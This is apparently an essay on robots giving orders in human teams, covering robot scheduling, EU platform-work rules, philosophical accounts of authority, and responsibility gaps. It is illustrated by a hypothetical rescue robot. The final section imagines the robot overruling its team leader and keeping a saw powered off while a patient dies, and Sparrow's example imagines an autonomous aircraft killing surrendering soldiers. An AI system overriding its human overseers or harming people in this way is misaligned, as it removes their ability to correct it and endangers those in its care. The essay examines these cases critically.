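Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protection of these workers, and the figures rely on workers' own reports. The figures also concern companies that can remove a worker within seconds and easily find another. A factory with a trained permanent workforce has more reason to be careful. People may also respond differently to a robot in the room. Gombolay (2017) found that people trusted and relied on a scheduling system more appropriately when it was a physical robot than when it was only a computer.

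A study of survey data from 14 industries in 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021 linked the spread of robots to a loss of meaning at work, according to TechRadar's *Industrial robots make work less meaningful for real people*. Industrial robots mostly weld, lift and carry, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot assigns the jobs. It does suggest that people can find their work less meaningful even when a robot has no authority over them, and a robot that also gave orders could make that worse.

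### Less drudgery, less favouritism and better coordination

Defenders of robot scheduling can reply that nobody wants to do much of the work it removes. Warehouse robots that bring goods to packers save them a lot of walking, and Gombolay and colleagues cite a 2011 CNN report that this made the workplace more pleasant. But that benefit comes from the robots carrying goods, not from any authority to assign work. The same robots also removed the packers' pauses by making sure they never had to wait for the next item. Planning can be drudgery too, as the participant with the headache found, and a robot removes that only if it makes at least some of the decisions.

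The argument about favouritism is stronger. One participant liked the robot's schedule because it could not reflect "the ego of the team leader". A program that assigns work based only on how long people take can't give the easy jobs to favourites, but it can still apply an unfair rule to everyone. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system was consistent, but it ignored the reasons for absence, which any decent manager would have noticed. One advantage of a written rule is that a court or a union can examine it if the company discloses it.

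Better coordination is the best-supported benefit, at least for tasks like the Lego model, where the jobs depended on each other and the program had accurate times for each. But the participants were beginners, so their results are a poor guide to how a robot would compare with an experienced factory supervisor. Gombolay and colleagues mention a study of aircraft carrier decks in which experienced operators sometimes planned better than optimisation software.

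Some of the harm to meaningful work also seems avoidable. *Job well robotized*, a study of service work, found that job satisfaction and a sense of meaning among people who worked with robots were mostly associated with how varied they found their tasks. If variety is the main cause, an employer could protect it by having the scheduler rotate jobs. But people who enjoy their work may see more variety in it, so the association does not prove that rotation would help.

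Some participants suggested that the robot propose a schedule that people could change, which would keep many of these benefits. In the experiment's shared arrangement, participants had to choose all their own jobs before the robot could start planning. A worker who only wanted to swap one job would take less time and disturb the schedule less. Gombolay and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so how much efficiency it would lose is unknown, but for ordinary work it looks like a better starting point than giving the robot the final decision. Efficiency alone would not settle whether the robot has any right to direct people.

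### Human review under the Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has a chapter on algorithmic management. The directive covers work through digital labour platforms such as delivery and taxi apps. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps.

Simet and Bacciarelli explain that under the EU directive on gig work, only a human may decide to suspend or fire a worker, and workers have a right to know how automated systems evaluate their performance. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can have a human review other significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Software may therefore still assign ordinary jobs by itself.

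Human review suits a decision such as a suspension, which happens at a definite moment and does obvious harm. It helps less when workers gradually lose skill or discretion, because that loss results from hundreds of assignments, none of them worth contesting on its own. The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. This may do more to prevent gradual losses, since representatives can object to the scheduling rule itself.

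Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that all but four had missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Germany had not published a draft law by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

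A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most platform workers in the EU cannot yet use these rules against a platform. Other laws already give some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for firing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands had not yet adopted the directive's rules.

Even full adoption of the directive would leave out most workplaces where people and robots work side by side. A factory or warehouse that employs its own staff is not a digital labour platform, and Eurofound reports that Germany does not currently plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. A courier whose app suspends her account would have the right to a human decision, but a warehouse worker whose robot supervisor gives her the same job every day would have to rely on her contract, her union or more general law.

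## Whether a machine can rightly direct a person

In the Lego experiments, the scheduling program planned the team's work faster than the participants could. But being good at making decisions doesn't always give someone the right to make them for other people. When a robot gives orders, this matters most if the person has to give something up to obey.

Suppose the rescue robot has attached vibration sensors to the walls of the damaged apartment block. Tomas is on the second floor with a patient whose legs are trapped. The robot detects that the east wall has started to move and tells Tomas to leave the building. He can't feel the wall moving, and the patient can't come with him.

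The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements give people reasons to believe, from practical authorities, whose directives give people reasons to act. If the robot reports that the wall will probably fall within ten minutes, Tomas has a reason to believe it, but he still decides what to do. If he has a duty to leave because the robot told him to, the robot has practical authority over him.

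In 1970 the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that nobody can have a duty to obey in this sense, because every rational person has a duty to judge for themselves what is right. On that view, neither the robot nor Vera, the team leader, can impose a duty to obey. The best-known reply, by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is also the most promising basis for a robot's authority, because it makes authority depend mainly on how well its holder decides.

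### Raz's account of legitimate authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, known as the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Raz had people and institutions in mind, so applying his account to a rescue robot goes beyond what he wrote.

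Raz starts with the dependence thesis, which says that authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. Tomas has reasons to stay alive, to care for his patient, and to avoid endangering the colleagues who would have to dig him out. The robot's order meets Raz's standard if it is based on these reasons, but not if the robot gives it because its manufacturer wants to avoid a lawsuit. Raz allows an authority to serve such reasons indirectly, so the robot could order Tomas out to keep a staircase clear for other rescuers, even if Tomas gains nothing from it.

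According to the normal justification thesis, the central part of the account, one person normally has authority over another if the second would probably act better on their own reasons by accepting the first's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Suppose that in 100 situations like this one, Tomas would make the right choice 70 times by himself and 90 times if he always did what the robot told him. If the mistakes are about equally serious in both cases, the robot meets the condition.

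This justifies authority only over particular people and particular matters. If Idris, who works the hydraulic jacks, understands moving walls well enough to do better than the robot, the robot would have authority over Tomas but not over Idris. Its skill at predicting collapses also gives it no authority over which patient Tomas should treat first. Raz also thought that much of governments' authority comes from their ability to coordinate people. A robot could have a similar claim if the only staircase can bear one person at a time and everyone has to leave in a set order.

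According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains this with Raz's comparison to a court ruling. Once the judge has weighed both sides, the parties must act on the ruling, not on their own view of the case. If the robot has weighed the wall's movement against the time Tomas needs, he shouldn't weigh them again and stay because the wall looks solid to him.

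An authority's directive pre-empts only some of a person's own reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manager's instructions replace an employee's own views about efficiency, but perhaps not the employee's reasons to avoid something dangerous or immoral. This limit matters for robots because a directive can hardly replace reasons that the authority never considered. If the robot's software represents walls and exits but not patients, its order can settle whether the wall is dangerous, but not whether Tomas should leave someone behind.

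Some critics object that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replied that people should disregard a directive only when it is clearly mistaken, and that they can look for clear mistakes without reconsidering every order. If the robot sends Tomas down a staircase that he can see is on fire, he can refuse without reconsidering the question of the wall.

Raz added an independence condition because on some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would choose himself, but it would still be better to leave the choice to him. When a wall may be about to fall, it is more important that the judgment is correct than that people make it themselves. But perhaps Tomas should decide for himself whether to risk his life to stay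 with a dying patient, provided that nobody else would have to risk theirs to rescue him.

### Giving a robot's orders great weight

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, Himma (2007) argued that people can usually benefit from someone's greater skill by giving that person's judgement great weight, without letting it replace their own. Himma points to patients with cancer who check their doctor's advice against the latest research. In most disagreements they should probably still follow the doctor's recommendation, but they can do so without giving up their right to decide.

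Himma makes an exception for cases where the gap in competence is so large that second-guessing the expert would probably do harm. He considers it a question of fact how often such cases arise. He doesn't discuss robots, but a simple calculation shows what the answer would depend on for Tomas.

Let e be the proportion of the robot's evacuation orders that are mistaken. Let s be the probability that Tomas recognises a mistaken order and stays, and w the probability that he wrongly rejects a correct one. Let M be the harm of obeying a mistaken order and R the harm of rejecting a correct one. Treating the orders as weighty advice is better than always obeying them if

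e · s · M > (1 − e) · w · R

Suppose that 10 percent of the orders are mistaken, Tomas recognises 60 percent of those, and following a mistaken order does as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Using his own judgement is then better than always obeying if he wrongly rejects fewer than about 1 in 15 correct orders. If only 1 percent of the orders are mistaken, the limit is about 1 in 165. If rejecting a correct order is also ten times as harmful, because he would probably die, the limit drops to about 1 in 1,650. Few people could be that reliable in a damaged building with an injured patient in front of them.

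Himma's objection is therefore strong when the robot is only moderately accurate or often lacks information that the person has, but weak when the robot is very accurate and has a narrow task. Alzamili's driving experiment fits this pattern, because hard protection did well only against hazards that the system could detect.

The calculation also assumes that Tomas knows the robot's error rate, and Placani doubts that people can always know whether an authority is legitimate. Raz himself required that they be able to know, because he thought their obedience is haphazard if they can't form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets his conditions. Placani raises three difficulties, none of them about robots.

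- The normal justification thesis may give people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without giving them a reason to believe that it is.
- People may be unable to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz conceded that in some cases this leaves it undetermined whether they are subject to an authority.
- Raz never fully explained what "right reason" requires, so people may disagree about whether an authority has helped them follow it.

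A defender of Raz could answer the first of these by saying that, on his account, having a duty just means having a reason of the right kind to do as directed, so there is no further fact about legitimacy to believe in. The other two are more serious, but they affect some of the robot's orders more than others. Everyone agrees that a rescuer should not be under a wall when it falls, and a rescue service can test beforehand how well the robot predicts collapses. But if the robot orders Tomas to another patient, people may disagree about which choice was right even when they know how both patients fared, so Tomas could have good grounds to trust the robot about walls but none to trust it about patients.

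Even a rescuer who has good reasons to trust the robot can't check those reasons while a wall is moving. The rescue service would have to check them in advance by testing the robot in buildings like the ones it will work in, and tell the crew how often it was wrong.

### Whether accuracy gives a right to command

Even if Tomas knows the robot is accurate, it may have no right to his obedience. Stephen Darwall illustrated this with a financial adviser whose client would earn more by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow a directive even if whoever issued it has no right to be obeyed. Raz could also have said that people are free not to pursue wealth at all, so the adviser's instructions are only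 recommendations. That second reply applies less well to Tomas, because he isn't free to disregard his colleagues' safety.

Thomas Christiano's example of George is harder for Raz to answer. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he would do the job worse than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders he slows weapons production, which is what he has most reason to do. The normal justification thesis therefore seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. Christiano concludes that legitimate authority must also be part of a minimally just system.

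Nathan Adams proposed that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with its power to change what people ought to do. A robot might be trustworthy in the sense of being reliable. It is much less clear that it could recognise this responsibility, although the people who deploy it can.

Responsibility is also central in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, where Owens argues that a binding command both takes a decision away from the person commanded and transfers responsibility for the act to the commander. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car. If the owner complains, the soldier can refer the owner to the officer. If the officer had merely asked, the soldier would have to answer for agreeing. A friend's request or a doctor's advice can also create an obligation, but the person who follows it remains responsible for doing so.

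Owens sets limits on this transfer. The soldier must still check that the officer has the power to give the order, and can't excuse an atrocity by pointing to the order. The soldier also remains responsible for whatever the order leaves open. If the officer says only to confiscate a car, and the soldier takes one that a family urgently needs, the family can blame the soldier for that choice.

Owens doesn't discuss machines, but his account creates a difficulty for them. Suppose Tomas obeys the robot, the wall stays up, and his patient dies alone. If Vera had given the order, the patient's family could ask her to justify it. The robot might be able to print its sensor readings, but it can't take the blame or owe anyone an apology. If Tomas has to obey the robot and still answer for the result, he is worse off than the soldier.

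Vera could solve much of this problem before the search begins by ordering everyone to leave whenever the robot tells them to. The order would then be hers, and the robot would only detect when it applied. Fire alarms work like this. People have a duty to leave when the alarm sounds because someone with authority over the building made that rule, and nobody thinks the alarm has a right to be obeyed. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, works the same way.

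This works best if Vera's rule is narrow. If she tells the team to leave when the robot detects a moving wall, she has made a decision that she can explain and defend. If she tells them to do whatever the robot says, she has decided very little, much like the officer who leaves the choice of car to the soldier. But the soldier, unlike the robot, can answer for that choice. If the robot's choice led to harm, the result might be what some philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which it seems fitting to hold someone responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

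In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma argues that one being can have authority over another only if both are aware of themselves and of each other, and able to communicate. He doesn't apply this to robots in that argument, but it would mean that a robot without self-awareness couldn't have authority over a person, however accurate it was. This supports treating the robot's orders as applications of a human rule. It doesn't show that a team would be wrong to follow a robot, because Himma bases his argument on how people use the word "authority".

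### Power exercised through AI systems

If the authority behind a robot's orders is always human, it matters which humans have it. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) examines how governments and technology companies use AI to exercise power, which he understands as the ability to substantially affect other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. If the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they have the power. If the system learns its own behaviour and works too fast or on too large a scale for them to control, Lazar thinks the system itself may have power. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples. In his view, a system can have power without being conscious or a moral agent.

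He argues that power needs a special justification even when people use it well, because it can limit individual freedom, place some people above others, and prevent a community from shaping its own life. Good results might outweigh these objections, but they don't fully answer them. Answering them fully requires meeting what he calls the "what", "how" and "who" standards. People must use power for justified ends, follow proper procedures, and have the authority to use it.

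Lazar illustrates the "who" standard with COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Google and Apple designed the underlying system to protect privacy, so it could not support contact tracing by health workers. Whether or not this was the right balance, Lazar objects that two companies made a decision that belonged to public health authorities.

Lazar does not discuss robots in teams, but a similar problem could easily arise with the rescue robot. Someone has to decide how likely a collapse must be before the robot orders a rescuer to leave a patient. If the manufacturer sets this threshold at 5 percent and sells the robot to 200 rescue services, a few engineers have decided how much risk thousands of rescuers may take for the people they are trying to save. Vera may not know that the setting exists. The rescue service should choose the figure, preferably after consulting its crews, because the crews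 will bear the consequences.

The "how" standard requires treating similar cases alike, giving people reasons they can understand, letting them challenge decisions, and reviewing the conduct of those in power. Tomas has no time to challenge an order while a wall is moving, but the robot can still give its reason in a few words, and the team can review the order afterwards and change the setting. When an order leaves more time, such as one about where to search next, the team has no excuse for postponing objections.

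Lazar also argues that power is more serious the more of a person's life it covers. A robot that can only order evacuations has great power over Tomas for a few minutes, while one that assigns his work, rates his performance and decides which patients he treats has power over most of his working life, even if each decision is minor. Raz assesses authority matter by matter, so his account could leave out this difference. A robot could decide each matter slightly better than Tomas would and still leave him with almost nothing to decide.

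### Miller's case for keeping robots as instruments

Seumas Miller thinks robots cannot hold any authority, because they are not moral agents. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, starts with two people lifting a piano onto a truck. Each lifts one end, neither could do it alone, and both aim at the same result. Miller calls this a joint action. A robot could take one end, but it would be carrying out a function people had programmed into it, not pursuing an aim of its own. He calls what robots do together "joint doings" instead.

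He allows that robots could fill simple roles in an organisation, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. But he thinks the roles of a doctor, teacher or police officer are different, because they exist to provide something that people need, such as health or security. His argument against robots in these roles runs as follows:

1. People who hold such roles have rights and duties, and many of these are moral.
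2. To have moral duties, one must be able to recognise moral considerations and act for their sake.
3. Robots cannot do this. They have no consciousness or emotions, and they don't care about anyone.
4. Robots therefore cannot hold these roles or the authority that comes with them.

Miller adds that robots can't choose their ultimate goals, while people in institutions constantly have to work out what their goals require. For example, the goal of winning the Second World War did not determine whether the United States should drop atomic bombs on Japan. People at many levels had to judge what winning meant in an unprecedented situation, and a machine trained on past cases could not have done this for them. He concludes that robots should remain instruments under human control.

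A robot might not need to recognise moral properties if it can detect physical features that go along with them. A military robot, for example, might treat anyone without a uniform or a weapon as a civilian. Miller thinks this approach faces obstacles that may be insurmountable. Physical signs can be unreliable, since terrorists can change their clothes. Moral principles also depend on one another, so programmers can't write a separate rule for each. Whether a risk to civilians is acceptable, for instance, depends partly on whether the attack is necessary. Events elsewhere, such as another battle, can also change what is right in the case at hand. Many decisions therefore require judgement that no precise rule can capture.

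These obstacles affect some orders more than others. Movement in a wall is a good sign that the wall is dangerous, and a wall can't deceive the sensors. No physical measurement is nearly as good a sign that Tomas has promised his patient he will stay. Miller's argument therefore counts much more against a robot that chooses between patients than against one that warns of a collapse.

The argument's last step also doesn't establish that people must keep robots under their control. A machine that can't hold authority could still give orders that people do well to follow, just as they do well to leave when a fire alarm sounds. To reach his conclusion, Miller must also claim that directing people usually requires moral judgement. That is plausible for a commander or a senior doctor, but less so for a narrow safety system.

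Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, take a less restrictive view. They describe current robots as semi-autonomous agents and compare them with search-and-rescue dogs. Nobody expects even a well-trained dog to decide which of two victims to save first, but rescuers still rely on dogs for other work. They propose that a person may work with an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe it will not violate the person's own moral, professional or legal duties. Otherwise people could avoid their duties by passing unpleasant tasks to a machine.

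They developed this principle for robots that carry out tasks, such as helping in surgery, and acknowledge that it may not apply everywhere. Extended to robots that give orders, it would mean that Vera may let the robot direct Tomas only if she reasonably believes it won't order anything she would be wrong to order herself. The robot would not have to be a moral agent, but someone would have to test its orders against her duties, which is feasible for evacuations but much harder for a robot that can order almost anything.

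### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, like Miller, doubt that anyone can reduce moral judgement to rules a machine could follow. But they also argue that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if they always made the right decision, because a machine can't act for moral reasons.

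Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys all the rules of war and kills only legitimate targets, as a good soldier would, but most people would still find something seriously wrong with sending him to fight. The three philosophers conclude that it matters why someone kills. On some theories, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and on others it requires seeing a consideration as counting in favour of an action. The philosophers think a machine is capable of neither.

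The racist soldier is an imperfect comparison, because he has terrible reasons and a machine has none. Someone who feels neither hatred nor concern for the people he kills is a closer comparison. But many people may find that case less disturbing, or disturbing mainly because they would expect such a person to do something terrible later. A machine that had reliably made good decisions would not give them the same reason for fear.

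A related objection is that machines violate human dignity when they make life-and-death decisions. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality. On this view, taking a life requires someone who can understand what is being lost and could decide to show mercy, whereas a machine processes its target as data.

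Heyns was writing about weapons, and a rescue robot is meant to save people. But if it orders Tomas to leave one patient for another, the first may die as a result. Her family could object that nobody who understood the value of her life considered whether to give up on her. This objection has little force if the robot orders him to leave because a wall is moving, and a person decided beforehand that rescuers should leave when that happens.

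Those who would accept machine decisions can reply that the people at risk care most about surviving. Suppose that human leaders would save 50 of every 100 people trapped in collapsed buildings and robots would save 60. Someone who doesn't know whether or where they will be trapped has good reason to prefer the robots. It would be strange to let ten more people die so that someone with the right motives could make the decisions.

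However, the totals can hide an unfair distribution. Suppose 10 of the 100 victims can't call out, and the robot finds people mainly by their voices. It might save 60 of the 90 who can call out and none of the others, while human leaders would save 44 of the 90 and 6 of the 10. The robot saves more people overall, but someone who can't call out has no reason to prefer it. Anyone who argues from outcomes has to consider who benefits, and the rescue service has to look for such differences before it uses the robot.

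People also act for bad reasons. An exhausted team leader might choose the nearer patient to avoid climbing the stairs, or the one who reminds her of her son. If decisions are acceptable only when someone makes them for the right reasons, many human decisions fail too. This reply shows that human control doesn't guarantee good motives, not that motives are unimportant. Vera can notice that she is favouring someone and correct herself, and her colleagues can criticise her for it, whereas someone else has to discover a robot's bias and change its software.

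Perhaps the strongest reply is that a robot may just be carrying out a decision that people made earlier. Hospitals and ambulance services already write rules for deciding whom to treat first. If doctors have decided that a patient who is bleeding heavily comes before one with a broken leg, and the robot applies this rule, then the doctors made the choice, and they had moral reasons for it.

This reply is stronger when the rule settles more of the decision in advance. Doctors who write the bleeding rule know roughly what orders it will produce, but doctors who tell a learning system to "save as many as possible" might not foresee that it will abandon everyone above the third floor. If we apply Lazar's test of effective control, it is misleading to call an order the decision of the people who set the rule when they could not have predicted it and had no chance to stop it.

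### Whether capable AI systems change the argument

Miller limits his argument to existing and near-future robots because he thinks nobody can yet confirm or refute claims about later ones. Although his article appeared in 2025, when large language models could already discuss moral problems at length, his account of how machines handle morality mainly concerns physical signs, precise rules and correlations in past data.

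His claim that robots cannot recognise moral properties combines three abilities that a system might have: picking out the facts that matter morally, such as a promise or a refusal of consent; understanding why they matter; and caring about them and acting for their sake.

Language models seriously weaken the first part of the claim. They can interpret ordinary descriptions of a situation, so they don't need a separate sensor or rule for each moral consideration. If told about Tomas's situation, a current model can point out that he made a promise, that his colleagues would have to risk their lives to dig him out, and that these considerations conflict. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, by now an old model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in a New York Times ethics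 column.

That study measured how good the advice seemed to readers, not whether it was right. The letters to the column also described each problem in words, so their writers had already done part of the hard work of noticing what mattered. A rescue robot would have to notice through dust and noise, perhaps within seconds, that a patient is pleading with Tomas to stay. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that machines can respond only to crude signs such as uniforms.

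It is harder to say whether such systems understand why a promise matters. They can explain why and apply the explanation to new cases, which is much of the evidence people use to judge each other's understanding. Miller could reply that this still isn't moral understanding, which he thinks requires emotions and concern for others. Good advice doesn't settle that question, since a system could give the same advice with or without concern for Tomas.

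Recent AI therefore weakens Miller's argument that robots can't keep track of moral considerations, but has much less effect on his claim that they can't be accountable for their decisions. A robot that recognizes moral considerations better could be a much more useful adviser to the rescue team. Before Vera orders Tomas to leave, for example, it could tell her about a promise he made that she didn't know about. But better moral recognition would not by itself justify letting the robot decide whether he must break that promise.

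## Who is responsible when a mixed team does harm

When a decision harms people, they usually want someone to answer for it, and a robot can't. Suppose the rescue robot is allowed to cut the power to any tool if it detects gas, and to keep the power off for ten minutes even if Vera, the team leader, objects. Tomas is sawing through a beam to free a patient. The robot's gas reading rises slightly, so the robot cuts the power. Vera tries to turn the saw back on, but the robot has the authority to overrule her. The patient dies before the ten minutes are up.

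Investigators find that steam from a burst pipe, not gas, had raised the reading. The robot's software learns from each search, and in three earlier searches a similar small rise had been the first sign of a leak. Nobody had broken a rule or skipped a test. The engineers had tested the software before selling it, the rescue service had trained its crew, and Vera and Tomas did what they had learned to do.

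### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly set two conditions on responsibility for harm. The control condition requires that the person could decide freely and had a real alternative. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not meet it. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew the relevant facts, including what their action was likely to cause, so it excuses a nurse who gives the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle. Neither excuse works if the lack of control or knowledge was the person's own fault. A driver who ignored a brake warning light for weeks is still responsible when the brakes fail.

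With ordinary machines, these conditions divide responsibility between the maker and the user. Matthias illustrated this with a candle in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect that from normal use. A manual divides responsibility in the same way for a more complicated device, because it tells the operator what to expect.

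Matthias thought that machines which learn during use would upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

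1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has better information than any human or works too fast.
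4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias called these cases the responsibility gap. He wanted people to find a way to deal with the gap, both morally and legally. He did not conclude that they should stop using learning machines, and he thought most citizens would not accept giving them up.

The argument is weakest where it infers a lack of responsibility from unpredictable behaviour. Matthias considered the reply that people can predict a machine's errors statistically, but dismissed it because a statistic doesn't guarantee that any particular error won't happen. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing when the harm will occur. Suppose tests show that 1 in 100 of the robot's power cuts is mistaken, and the rescue service expects 300 cuts a year. The head of the service can expect about three mistaken cuts a year and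 decide whether that is acceptable, even though she can't know which ones they will be.

This reply is less convincing when the robot keeps learning after it has been tested. The engineers tested the rescue robot before the three searches that changed how it interpreted small rises in the gas reading. If its true error rate is now 1 in 20, the service can expect fifteen mistaken cuts a year, though its head agreed to a risk of only three.

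### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Matthias's argument leaves open whether people may use a machine when nobody is responsible for its actions. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that they may not do so in war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of surrendering soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should face trial when an aircraft does it.

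1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they could neither predict nor control what it would choose after learning from experience.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders did not determine which targets the weapon chose.
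4. The weapon is not responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment could be appropriate, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The claim about the officer is the most disputable. Sparrow accepted that officers are responsible when artillery shells miss their target and kill someone else, because they took that risk when they ordered the shot. He thought the comparison would fail once a weapon really chose its own targets. But an officer who knows that a weapon sometimes kills people who are surrendering, and sends it out anyway, can be blamed for that decision. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also rejected Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that existing moral ideas about war can settle who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

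Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commanders don't control, but they don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to be fully responsible for it. He concluded that an army that uses autonomous weapons must be unfair either to the people the weapons kill, if nobody is held responsible, or to the commanding officer, if the officer is held responsible for everything.

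### Four gaps in one accident

"Responsible" can mean several things, and the rescue accident may leave a responsibility gap in one sense but not another. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

Culpability means deserving blame for doing wrong. A culpability gap arises when everyone involved has a good excuse. The engineers could not predict what the software would learn from three searches, the rescue service relied on their tests, and Vera could not turn the power back on. This can happen without AI. In large organisations, many people each contribute a little to a bad result and none of them deserves much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that AI makes the problem worse, and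 that people who regularly expect an excuse have less reason to be careful.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, whether or not one did anything wrong. The patient's daughter asks Tomas why he stopped sawing. He can tell her that the robot cut the power, but neither he nor Vera can explain why it did so after such a small rise in the reading. Even if Tomas did nothing wrong, he can't give the daughter the explanation she is asking for.

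Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Suppose the city council asks the head of the rescue service why the robot can keep the power off for ten minutes, and she replies that the manufacturer chose that figure and treats its reasons as a trade secret. The council then cannot question the people who made the decision.

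Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm and to make sure a system does some good. A gap arises when people don't realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The engineers saw their job as preventing explosions, so they never asked what might happen to a patient during ten minutes without power. The rescue service assumed that safety settings were the manufacturer's business.

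Closing the last of these gaps would also narrow the others. If the engineers had known it was their job to ask about patients, they could not have used ignorance as an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci made a similar point about a manager who allows a car onto public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Others can fairly blame the manager for that decision, even though nobody could have predicted the crash.

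They also argued that better explanations of how the software works would not be enough. Suppose the engineers could show, a week later, exactly how the software had learned from the three searches. Tomas could then answer the daughter's question, but the explanation would have come too late to help anyone prevent her father's death.

### Nyholm's answer

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that arguments like Sparrow's mistakenly treat robots as if they acted alone. Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car is an agent of a kind. It pursues a goal, follows rules, and defers to people who can stop or change it. But it can't understand criticism of its actions or defend them, as a responsible agent can, and it doesn't choose its own goals. He compares it to a small child raking leaves because a parent asked her to, while the parent watches and corrects her. The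 child does most of the work, but the two are acting together, and the parent is in charge.

Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, the child holds the gun and does most of the work, and the adult would step in if necessary. The adult is clearly responsible. He thinks most current robots are in the child's position, so the important question is which of the humans who direct, monitor and can change a robot are most responsible for what it does.

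Nyholm and Sparrow both argue from examples about children but reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. In Nyholm's example, the adult in the bank is standing next to the child and could stop her, while Sparrow's commanders have sent children into battle, where no one controls them. Yet most people would say that such a commander is to blame for much of what the children do, because he chose to arm people he couldn't control. Sparrow's own example therefore gives some support to holding people responsible for decisions they delegate.

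Nyholm also denies that unpredictability by itself removes responsibility. Someone who uses a dangerous device that works at random, knowing they can't predict or control it, is responsible for the harm it does. He thinks a gap in responsibility could arise only if the machine were also an agent acting independently of people.

### When the robot can overrule its supervisor

Nyholm's account depends heavily on people being able to supervise a robot and stop it. In the rescue accident, Vera supervised the robot but could not overrule it. Nyholm proposed five questions for deciding who is most responsible for what a car or military robot does. The table applies them to the rescue robot, first as if Vera could turn the power back on, and then as the accident happened.

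| Question | If Vera can restore the power | If the robot can keep it off |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the robot? | Vera | Vera, but only by watching it |
| Who can stop it? | Vera, at once | Nobody for ten minutes |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The manufacturer's and the rescue service's | The manufacturer's and the rescue service's |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | Vera and Tomas | Vera and Tomas |
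| Who understands broadly how it works? | The engineers, and Vera to some extent | The engineers, and Vera to some extent |

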